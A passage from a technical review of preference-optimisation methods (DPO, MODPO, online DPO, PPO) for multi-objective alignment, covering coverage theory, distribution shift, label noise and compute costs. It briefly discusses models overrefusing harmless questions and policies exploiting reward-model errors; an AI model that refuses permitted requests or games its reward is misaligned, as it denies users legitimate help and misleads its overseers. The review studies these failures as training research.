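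A method that samples from Policy 2 finds C in more than half of the responses, and each of those responses incurs a KL penalty of log(0.55 / 0.10), or 1.7. Policy 2's average penalty is 0.70, against 0.15 for Policy 1, so Policy 2 does better on the full objective only if the reward model scores C above 2.2. Sampling shows how far the policy has drifted, but the score for C still comes from a reward model trained on the same comparisons of A and B.

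Drift can be measured without a reward model. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) applies the DPO loss to the fixed dataset and estimates the KL penalty from extra, unscored responses sampled from the policy. In the example, among policies with the right ratio of A to B, the one with the lowest KL divergence generates C about 12% of the time.

On Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO, and a GPT-4-judged win rate of 51%, compared with 44%. It still fell short of published PPO results. Controlling drift probably explains only part of PPO's advantage, and Song and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also generalise better.

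### How much coverage each method needs

Coverage measures how well the training data represents the responses a policy generates. Song and colleagues assume the reference model generated the data and measure coverage with the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Global coverage means this ratio stays below a constant C_glo for every response and every possible policy. DPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is then at most proportional to C_glo √ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implied rewards on the reference model's responses.

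Without global coverage, DPO provably has no guarantee, even when ε is tiny. The proof uses three responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives C zero probability. Suppose the best policy divides all its probability between A and B, and DPO's implied reward is 0.01 too low for both. With β at 0.1, the probabilities of A and B each fall by about 10%, and the lost probability goes to C. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

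Reinforcement learning requires coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, which clipping can ensure, the optimised policy's KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. Beyond that limit, the KL penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. The shortfall is then at most proportional to C_local √ε, where C_local is the largest ratio among policies within the limit. C_local never exceeds C_glo, so for the same reward error this guarantee is at least as good as DPO's.

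This result assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that their rewards are bounded, and that reinforcement learning finds the optimum, which PPO often fails to do. The reward model's scores must also be bounded, because an unbounded score for C would make reinforcement learning fail in the same way.

Neither guarantee is tight enough to predict what a real language model will do. Such a model gives every response some probability, so global coverage technically holds. But a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰, which makes C_glo extremely large. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, similarly warn that a reference model can give every response some probability and still provide poor statistical coverage. The local guarantee is also loose. When R′ is 1 and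 β is 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 20, and the ratio for an individual response can grow exponentially with that divergence. The theory shows that DPO's worst case is worse, but it doesn't show how often that case occurs.

Xu, Fu and colleagues had already proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO can't reach. In their example, the reference model splits its probability evenly between responses A and B, and the only comparison favours A. One policy that minimises the DPO loss gives A 10% of the time and a third response, C, 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that policy because the reference model never gives C. Song and colleagues object that this example needs annotators who always prefer A, which implies an infinite reward gap. Their own proof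 avoids that assumption.

The theorem also implies that if PPO reaches a bad policy by exploiting an error in the reward model, that policy minimises the DPO loss too, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the risk of learning such a policy. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

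### When a model can generalise beyond the data

The three-response example leaves out generalisation. If annotators prefer answers that cite two sources to answers that cite one, a model may learn to cite three, which can be an improvement even though nobody judged such an answer.

Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 numerical features, with comparisons among only the first 50. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. They then simulated 500 responses with no shared features and comparisons among half of them. DPO again raised the average probability of the unseen responses, even though the data gave no information about which of them were good. A fixed dataset can therefore leave out some good responses, as long as it is varied enough to show which features matter.

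Offline methods have respectable guarantees when the dataset has enough coverage. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), which adds a term that discourages over-optimisation. VPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives an offline guarantee for using the plain estimates without such a correction. Reaching a shortfall of ε then takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. The paper defines coverage over pairs of responses, which makes the requirement stricter than it looks. If a policy produces each of two responses five times as often as the dataset does, the coefficient for that pair is 25.

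Even with good coverage, the methods can also perform differently if the policy or reward model is too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best behaviour, reinforcement learning finds the best policy available, while DPO may not. Online DPO can't always close this gap, even with a specially designed sampling scheme. If the policy can represent the best behaviour but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning. Developers may well face this second case, since they often use a reward model much smaller than the policy.

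Reward models can also have an advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. After n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reduce the error to about k log d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these bounds are 1,000/n and about 69/n, ignoring constants. The advantage comes from learning the reward separately, before the policy samples anything.

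### One dataset for the whole front

With several objectives, the best policy changes with the weight vector, and so does the coverage it needs. Suppose A is a plain answer to a risky question, B is a refusal and C is an answer with safety advice. Their helpfulness rewards are 8, 0 and 6, and their harmlessness rewards are 0, 8 and 6. With β at 1 and the same reference model as before, the optimal policies are:

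| Weight on helpfulness | Plain answer (A) | Refusal (B) | Answer with advice (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| 0 | under 0.1% | 97% | 3% |

A dataset of plain answers and refusals covers both ends of the Pareto front well but misses the most common response in the middle. Someone who tested only the two single-objective models would not notice this gap. Most users who care about both objectives would also want a model from the middle.

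Latham and Moharrami's analysis quantifies this kind of difference. They study a policy that maximises one group's reward while keeping another group's above a minimum. Both groups judge the same pairs of responses, and the error bound depends on how the policy's responses compare, on average, with those the annotators judged. Each point on a front would therefore have its own bound. But the analysis assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and Latham and Moharrami stress that the guarantee holds on average over a fixed distribution of prompts, not under distribution shift.

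Gupta and colleagues note that the datasets for different objectives are usually disjoint. The helpfulness data may consist of ordinary questions, and the harmlessness data of attempts to provoke unsafe answers. A reward model for harmlessness may then have been trained on few responses like those in the helpfulness data, and a reward model for helpfulness on few like those in the harmlessness data.

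Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, derived an upper bound on the error of offline training with the same number of comparisons for each objective. The bound depends on the objective whose dataset has the worst coverage. If the harmlessness comparisons vary too little in some important respect, more helpfulness comparisons can't make up for it. The bound also grows with the number of objectives m as m^(3/2), so going from two objectives to four makes it about 2.8 times as large, other things being equal. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

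This problem can affect the margin in MODPO's loss, because the harmlessness reward model may score unfamiliar responses from the helpfulness data. Suppose the model overestimates a harmlessness gap by 1 point, the weight on harmlessness is 0.8 and β is 0.1. The error shifts the optimal log-probability ratio by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, which changes the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of about 3,000. The original safety experiments avoided this risk because BeaverTails has both labels for every pair.

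MORLHF would make the same error if its reward model scored the same two responses, so the error isn't specific to offline training. MODPO's reward models score a fixed set of responses, so a developer can ask people to check a sample before training begins. This is a practical advantage over MORLHF, where the responses keep changing during training.

### The reward model has to guess too

Defenders of offline training reply that sampling only moves distribution shift to the reward model. In the first example, a reward model trained on A and B still has to give C some score. If that score is 3.2, the optimum of reinforcement learning is Policy 2, the same policy that DPO could not rule out. The KL term penalizes this mistake but doesn't correct it.

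Training also exploits such errors, because a policy that samples many responses and learns to repeat the high-scoring ones will repeat some that the reward model overrates along with the good ones. With several objectives, there are several reward models to exploit, and a response may resemble the training data of one but not another. An error in the helpfulness model does the most damage when helpfulness has a high weight, so over-optimisation can affect one end of the front and leave the other intact.

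A separate reward model may predict preferences over new responses more accurately than DPO does. Zhang tested this with HH-RLHF prompts and Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so the correct answer was known for every new response. The ordinary reward model and the DPO policy started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same comparisons. On newly generated responses, the reward model predicted the true preferences more accurately than DPO's log-probability ratios did.

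*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers a possible explanation for how reinforcement learning gains from a reward model that adds no information about human preferences. On many tasks, recognising a good response is easier than writing one. A developer can therefore learn a relatively simple judge first, then search only among policies that are optimal for simple judges, a much smaller set than all possible policies. DPO has to search the larger set directly. This explanation suggests that offline training should make better use of reward models, as Zhang's method does.

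There is less direct evidence on over-optimisation than there is theory. For online training, MAESTRO still led under reward models not used in training, which is evidence against severe over-optimisation. For offline training, Song and colleagues trained both DPO and HyPO for five passes through the summarisation data. DPO drifted further from the reference model than HyPO did, even though DPO's loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

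A worse failure occurred in programming, when Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on correct and incorrect solutions from CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. The share of test problems solved fell from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless snippets. The labels were sound, so faulty judging didn't cause the failure. Distribution shift can't be the whole explanation either, because iterative DPO, which adds fresh responses, solved only 3.2%. PPO reached 22.4%, but its reward came from test-case results, so this is little evidence of how it would perform with a learned reward model.

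One defence is to be pessimistic about responses that the data doesn't cover. Xiong and Singh's offline method looks for rewards that fit the comparisons but make the best achievable score low. In the first example, it would give C a low score, and the policy would avoid it. Their online method instead favours rewards that make the best achievable score high. The policy then tries C, people judge it, and their judgements improve the next reward estimate. Optimism works only with new judgements, because a mistakenly high score for C would stay high if the reward model were frozen.

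Xiong and Singh's online guarantee doesn't depend on a fixed dataset's coverage, but it includes a factor that grows with exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. They didn't test their rules on language models. In their experiments, they instead combined the predictions of three policies they had already trained with PPO.

### What new labels change

Xu and colleagues come closest to testing refreshed labels with two objectives in their experiments on SafeRLHF. They combined the safety and helpfulness labels by preferring the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. In the iterative runs, a learned reward model labelled the new responses, and the latest policy became the reference model for the next round.

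| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from a general instruction-tuned model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after imitating safe responses from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs whose safety labels matched | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| One round of iterative DPO | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after imitating safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

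The first two rows are good evidence that distribution shift matters. Bringing the starting model closer to the dataset improved both objectives without new preference labels. Training on new responses then made the model safer but less helpful. Filtering the old dataset had a similar effect, so some of the safety gain may come from cleaner labels rather than new responses. PPO was far more helpful at nearly the same level of safety, and new responses alone did not match its helpfulness.

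These runs updated the responses and their labels but kept the judge fixed, as do most of the multi-objective methods described so far. OGC-DPO is the main exception.

The theory makes a stronger case for collecting new judgements during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses a version of online DPO in which each batch of responses is labelled according to the true preferences. If the first batch is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to the optimum, so the next batch contains more of the responses the optimal policy would write, and its labels are more informative. To reach an error of ε, this procedure needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), whereas a learner restricted to the starting model's responses needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, those factors are about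 4.6 and 10,000, and both multiply the same measure of coverage.

That lower limit applies to every method whose preference labels are all for the starting model's responses. This includes MORLHF with reward models trained on those labels, however many new responses the policy samples. The result supports collecting new preference labels from people, but not sampling new responses and scoring them with a reward model trained on the old labels.

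Another option, proposed in the same analysis, is to choose pairs in advance so that the comparisons cover every relevant direction in the feature space, rather than having the questions follow the policy step by step. Under the analysis's assumptions, which include linear features and accurate labels, two rounds of training are then enough, and the result no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the optimal policy. A developer with a fixed labelling budget may therefore gain more from a more varied set of comparisons than from a longer online run.

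## Whether on-policy data gives better trade-offs

In theory, new preference labels make training more efficient, but most online methods collect only new responses and score them with frozen reward models. Only experiments can show whether training on these responses gives better Pareto fronts than training on a fixed dataset. The ideal experiment would change only the source of the responses and keep the starting model, judge and loss the same. Researchers have come close to this with a single objective. With several objectives, the most direct comparison is in an appendix to a paper by Gupta and colleagues.

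### Reinforcement learning, online DPO and MODPO side by side

Gupta and colleagues trained separate PaLM 2 models with a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 on one objective and the remainder on the other. They did this with REINFORCE, online DPO and MODPO, on both HH-RLHF and Reddit TL;DR.

MODPO's front was strong on HH-RLHF but poor on TL;DR. Online DPO did well on both, roughly matching MO-ODPO, which uses a single prompt-conditioned model for every weighting of the objectives. The REINFORCE models had better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups, but MO-ODPO still dominated them.

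Gupta and colleagues suggest that MODPO performed poorly on TL;DR because the reward models for quality and factual support were trained on such different data. A small β magnifies errors in MODPO's margin, and β was only 0.01 here. With equal weights, an error of 0.1 in the difference between two responses' margin rewards would make their relative probability wrong by a factor of about 150. Online DPO uses its reward models only to rank the two responses, so the same error has no effect unless it changes their order.

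Both datasets are off-policy, since they are older than PaLM 2 and contain none of its responses. MODPO did poorly on TL;DR but well on the other dataset, so the match between the two objectives' data may have mattered more here than who wrote the responses.

This comparison again relies on single runs, so only large differences are meaningful, such as the one between MODPO's results on the two datasets. MODPO and online DPO train on different responses, and they also differ in how those responses are judged, because MODPO learns one objective directly from preference labels. The reward models used to train the online methods also scored every front, which favours those methods. Each model trained for one epoch, which takes much less computation for MODPO because it generates no responses. The results suggest that online DPO is more dependable across datasets, but they don't show why.

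They do confirm that fresh responses are not enough by themselves, because REINFORCE had them too and still did worse than online DPO.

### Baselines called MODPO

Later papers give mixed assessments of MODPO. It did well in Gupta and colleagues' own test on HH-RLHF, but they write that experiments by Yang and colleagues, who introduced Rewards-in-Context, show its limited efficacy. Some baselines called MODPO are different methods, so it helps to check what a paper means by the name.

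In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a model that rewrites other models' responses to improve them on chosen objectives. Their "MODPO" baseline implements Controllable Preference Optimization, which puts target scores in the prompt and has no margin in its loss. They set every target to its maximum, so any increase in a score reduces the distance to its target by the same amount, and ranking responses by distance is the same as ranking them by total score. The baseline is therefore ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by an equally weighted sum of scores, with a fixed tag in the prompt.

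It is still an offline method, and the same experiments include MORLHF with equal weights. Both methods started from LLaMA2-Chat-7B, and GPT-4 compared their responses with reference responses from each dataset:

| Dataset and objective | Offline baseline called MODPO | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| HH-RLHF: humour | 78.0% | 77.5% |
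| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 43.4% | 33.7% |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 37.2% | 26.1% |
| UltraFeedback: helpfulness | 25.0% | 33.7% |

The offline model dominates on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback it has the higher average, but neither model dominates the other. The two methods also learned from different judges. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, which also judged the final responses, while MORLHF relied on small reward models trained on half of the data. This gave the offline method an advantage unrelated to where its responses came from. Each method also produced only one model per dataset, so we can learn little from these results about the rest of either front.

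### How often responses need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a cleaner test with one objective at a time. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the training responses. The same judge scored the responses in every setting.

For mathematics, a program judged each response by checking its final answer, and each pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one. For general requests, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A frozen reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair.

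The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of general requests, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
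| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the responses helped on all four benchmarks, most of all on AlpacaEval. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update, so the training responses can lag well behind the policy without losing the benefit, at least on that task.

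The results for general requests are less clear. Refreshing every 10 updates gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than refreshing every 5, but a clearly lower Arena-Hard score. Lanchantin and colleagues found refreshing every 100 updates too unstable with their settings for this task. With only 1,000 prompts, 100 updates meant about three passes through the set.

This is strong evidence that fresh responses matter, because the offline run had the same judge, prompts and loss. However, some of the DPO runs updated the reference model along with the copy. This lets the policy move further from the starting model for the same KL penalty, so part of the gain could come from greater drift. The experiments also used only one starting model.

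The choice of loss made less difference. GRPO and online DPO each led on one of the two benchmarks of general requests. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues also added the GRPO loss to a version of the DPO loss and found no substantial difference. In the multi-objective experiments of Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, online DPO clearly beat reinforcement learning. But they used REINFORCE, which learns from single responses, while GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, as DPO does.

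### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Fresh responses could help by supplying better examples to copy or more relevant mistakes to avoid. Imitating the best new responses should capture most of the benefit if good examples matter most, but if mistakes matter most, the loss has to make bad responses less likely.

Online DPO can produce more pairs that discourage a bad habit as the habit grows, whereas the pairs in a fixed dataset stay the same. For example, suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless questions at the start, and training for harmlessness raises this to 20%. If the model writes two responses to each question, the share of pairs with exactly one refusal rises from about 4% to 32% (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). As long as the judge prefers the answer to the refusal, these pairs train the model to refuse harmless questions less often.

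Researchers were already debating such explanations in 2024, mostly for single-objective training. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations based on the data, the optimisation, the loss and model size. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues studied when on-policy sampling and contrastive losses help, and argued in their paper's title for training on "suboptimal, on-policy data". Zhang thought both studies overlooked the quality of the reward model.

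Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether more mistakes per prompt would help. Their usual method paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer, chosen at random. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one barely changed performance, and adding an imitation term for the correct answers didn't help either. One mistake per prompt therefore seems to be enough, but these results don't show how well the model would learn with none.

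The closest evidence from training with several objectives is that Rewards-in-Context, which learns only by imitation, stopped improving before MO-ODPO did. But MO-ODPO also generated new training responses far more often.

### A separate judge

The third explanation is that iterative DPO's advantage comes from its judge, a separate preference model that labels its new responses. Offline DPO has no such model, so the two methods may perform differently even if they start from the same comparisons.

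Zhang found that the separate model was more accurate on new responses, whether it had to pick the best and worst of 2 candidates or of 16. It also estimated the probability of each preference more accurately.

One possible reason is that DPO is flexible enough to fit noise. Zhang trained a DPO policy and a separate preference model on HH-RLHF pairs with random labels, starting both from the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The DPO policy memorised the labels almost perfectly, and its predictions on correctly labelled pairs got worse. The preference model stayed near chance on both the random and the correct labels. It computes reward with one linear layer that turns the model's internal representation into a single number, while DPO adds up changes in the probability of every token. This fits the argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that judging responses is often easier to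 learn than writing them.

Zhang then gave offline training a separate judge. The resulting method, distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O), has two steps. The first trains a preference model on the fixed dataset, and the second uses the model's probabilities to soften the labels for DPO. If p̂ is the preference model's probability that y⁺ is better, the target probability is

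t = α + (1 − α) p̂

and the loss for each pair is

−t log p_θ − (1 − t) log(1 − p_θ)

where p_θ is the probability implied by the policy, the same σ(…) term as in the DPO loss. With α = 1, this is plain DPO, and with α = 0, only the preference model's probabilities count.

Suppose the preference model gives y⁺ a 60% chance of being better and α is 0.5. The target is then 0.8, and the loss is lowest when the value inside σ is about 1.4. Plain DPO treats the same label as certain, so its loss on that pair keeps falling as the policy pushes the two responses further apart. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, even though other annotators might have disagreed with it.

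In the main experiments, on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the reward model that supplied the true preferences also judged the results. The iterative methods ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts, and chose the best and worst of eight new responses. The table shows the final win rate, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the preferred responses in the dataset:

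| Source of the preference labels | Fixed dataset | Three rounds of new responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels, or the policy's own judgements for new responses | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Separate preference model that picks a winner | – | 72.7% |
| Separate preference model that gives a probability | 68.0% | 74.3% |

Training on new responses raised the win rate by 3.5 points without a separate preference model and by 6.3 points with that model's probabilities. Using those probabilities raised it by 4.7 points on the fixed dataset and by 7.5 points on new responses. Each change therefore helped more when combined with the other. In this test, DP3O closed only about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, although Zhang describes it as comparable to iterative DPO.

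Even these gains don't come purely from fresh responses. Choosing the best and worst of eight candidates produces pairs with clearer differences than those in the dataset, which could help even if an older model had written the responses. Iterative DPO also didn't overtake offline DPO until the third round. After the first round, its win rate was only 41.2%, well below offline DPO's.

DP3O's advantage depended on a good estimate of how certain each preference was, not just on softer labels. When Zhang replaced the separate preference model with the judgements implied by a DPO policy, the results were worse. Methods that softened every label by the same fixed amount did worse than plain DPO.

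The gains were smaller with larger models. Compared with plain DPO, DP3O raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. Its MT-Bench scores, which measure conversation quality, were the same as DPO's.

Zhang's explanation can't account for the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found, because their offline and online runs both used a separate judge. But it can explain why online methods beat plain DPO by more than fresh responses alone would suggest. Comparing DPO on human labels with online DPO on reward-model scores combines the effect of fresh responses with the effect of a separate judge.

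### When offline training keeps up or wins

Online training needs a judge that works on new responses. Zhang tested what happens when it doesn't, by adding noise to the preference labels used for training:

| Chance of reversing a label | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 30% label noise, DP3O overtook iterative DPO. With 45%, even plain offline DPO beat iterative DPO by a wide margin. The preference model had learned little from the noisy labels, but iterative DPO treated that model's choices as certain and trained on them for three rounds. Noise of 45% is extreme, since it leaves the labels almost random, but the ranking at 30% shows that a developer with unreliable labels may do better with offline training.

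With several objectives, the labels may be reliable for one and not for another. An online method could then improve the end of the Pareto front that favors the reliably labeled objective while damaging the other end. A single overall score might hide the damage.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for offline training in *OffSeeker*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent to answer difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. The agent first imitated 33,000 successful search records from stronger models, then trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of its own attempts. The researchers had a language model score these attempts before DPO began and added no new ones afterwards.

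The title of their paper says that online reinforcement learning is "not all you need" for such agents. OffSeeker did well for its size, but its closest rival, WebExplorer-8B, used online reinforcement learning and led on three of the six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after imitation | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
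| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer learned from different data, so the table can't show which kind of training works better. OffSeeker had far more examples to imitate, and after imitation alone it matched or beat WebExplorer on GAIA and WebWalkerQA.

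Comparing a single system before and after training is more informative, because much of the setup stays the same. DPO improved OffSeeker by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Online reinforcement learning improved the larger WebSailor-V2 by 8.1 points on GAIA and 15.8 on BrowseComp-ZH, but it barely changed DeepDive-9B, which lost 0.6 points on BrowseComp-ZH and gained 0.7 on BrowseComp. So online training can bring much larger gains than OffSeeker got from DPO, but it doesn't always.

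OffSeeker also tested offline training under favourable conditions. Its DPO pairs came from the same model that DPO then trained, so the data was on-policy at the start, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs. Its results support generating a good dataset with the starting model, but don't show that responses from other models would work as well.

### What changes with several objectives

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and general requests together. This isn't quite multi-objective alignment in the usual sense, because each prompt had only one kind of reward. But the results form a set of trade-offs between two skills:

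| Training data, all with online DPO | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| General requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| General requests, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then general requests | 33.3 | 78.8 |

The model trained on both mathematics and general requests scored 1.4 points lower on mathematics than the mathematics specialist, but it beat the general-request specialist on AlpacaEval. Four of the models are on the Pareto front, but the general-request specialist is not. That specialist had fewer training prompts than the other models, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.

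Training only on general requests reduced mathematics accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though the responses were always on-policy. On-policy data can't protect a skill that the training doesn't measure. The experiment has no offline counterpart, so it doesn't show whether on-policy data improves the trade-off.

The multi-objective evidence for the three explanations is uneven. The evidence for fresh responses includes Gupta and colleagues' comparison of MODPO with online DPO, which also changed the judge. Karouzos and Aletras showed that responses need to match the weights, but both versions of their method generated new responses throughout. The evidence for learning from mistakes comes from the comparison with Rewards-in-Context, which changed both the loss and how often the responses were refreshed.

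There is some indirect evidence that a separate judge helps. In the original safety tests, MODPO had better fronts than DPO loss weighting, which uses no separate reward models. This result is consistent with Zhang's explanation, but it could also arise because the two methods optimize for different targets.

DP3O could be extended to several objectives without changing its loss. For each weight vector w, the target probability could be σ(w·Δr), where Δr is the vector of reward differences between the two responses. Training would then keep the size of each preference, which MO-ODPO discards when it picks a winner. The reward models would need comparable scales, or the weights would not reflect the user's intended priorities.

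Applying Lanchantin and colleagues' design to MO-ODPO could directly test whether fresh responses give better trade-offs. The starting model would write pairs of responses at every weight setting, and the usual reward models would rank them. One policy would train only on those pairs, while others would replace them with new pairs every 100, 10 or 1 updates. Keeping the reference model fixed and reporting KL divergence alongside each front would make it much easier to attribute any difference in hypervolume to the age of the responses. Each interval would need several runs to separate small differences from chance.

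## What each approach costs to train

Generating new responses during training seems to help, at least with a single objective, but it takes time. Offline training clearly takes less compute for one model at one weight vector, but training a single online policy to cover a whole Pareto front can take less compute than training a set of offline models.

### One model at one weight vector

Zhou and colleagues measured how many GPU hours each method took to train one model. A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, and they used Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory.

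| Task | MODPO | MORLHF | MODPO's share of MORLHF's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 | 0.29 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 | 0.28 |

Both methods trained low-rank adapters over three passes through the data. With either method, training for question answering took more than twice as much compute as training for safety, probably because the texts were longer. A prompt and response together could be up to 1,424 tokens long for question answering and 256 for safety.

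Gupta and colleagues reported hours per epoch for their PaLM 2 models, which they trained on Google's TPU chips with responses of up to 128 tokens. An epoch took about 4.4 hours with reinforcement learning, 5.2 hours with MO-ODPO and 0.8 hours with the supervised loss of Rewards-in-Context. They gave no time for offline DPO. It should take longer than supervised training because each example has two responses, but it wouldn't need to generate responses during training.

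Switching from REINFORCE to the DPO loss made an epoch about 18% longer, which is evidence against the claim that policy gradients account for most of the compute in online training. PPO might have taken longer than either because it also trains a critic.

### Where the time goes

*RPEG* (2026) divides a PPO step into six operations: generating responses, running the reward model, the reference model and the critic on them, and updating the policy and the critic. Each extra objective adds another reward model to run.

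MODPO needs only the policy update, the reference model's log-probabilities and the margin scores. A developer can calculate these log-probabilities and margin scores once and store them, because the dataset, the reference model and the margin reward models stay fixed.

Generation is the slowest operation because each token depends on the ones before it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this dependence as the main bottleneck in online training. To write a 200-token response, the model has to run about 200 times in sequence, whereas a reward model can score the finished response in one run. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that the GPU also spends much of each run loading the model's parameters from memory. For a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating one batch typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

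The table draws on six recent papers on faster training that measured how much of the training time goes to generation: *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), *EfficientRollout* (2026), *SRT* (2026), *RLHFSpec* (2025), *RollPacker* (2025) and *History Rhymes* (2025).

| Source | What was trained | Time spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO | At least 50% |
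| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B, first 20 steps | 64% on average |
| *SRT* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average over four algorithms | 65% |
| *RLHFSpec* | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a critic | Over 68% |
| *RollPacker* | Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO, up to 16,000 tokens | About 70% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code and mathematics models, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% and 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | The same kind of training, 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

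If generation takes 65% to 70% of training time, removing it leaves 30% to 35%. MODPO's 28% to 29% is close to that, and MODPO also saves the time spent on the critic. The comparison is only rough because most of these measurements come from reasoning models, which write far longer responses than those in the multi-objective experiments. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that generation's share also depends on model size, the task, the number of responses per prompt and the compute needed to score them.

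Offline training should therefore save more compute when responses are long. The compute needed for online training is also harder to predict, because responses can lengthen as the policy learns. In one run described in *History Rhymes*, the average length grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps.

In online training, a few long responses can also leave most of the hardware idle. When *EfficientRollout* timed a batch from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 99% of the responses finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. In offline training, the lengths are known in advance, so a developer can group responses of similar length.

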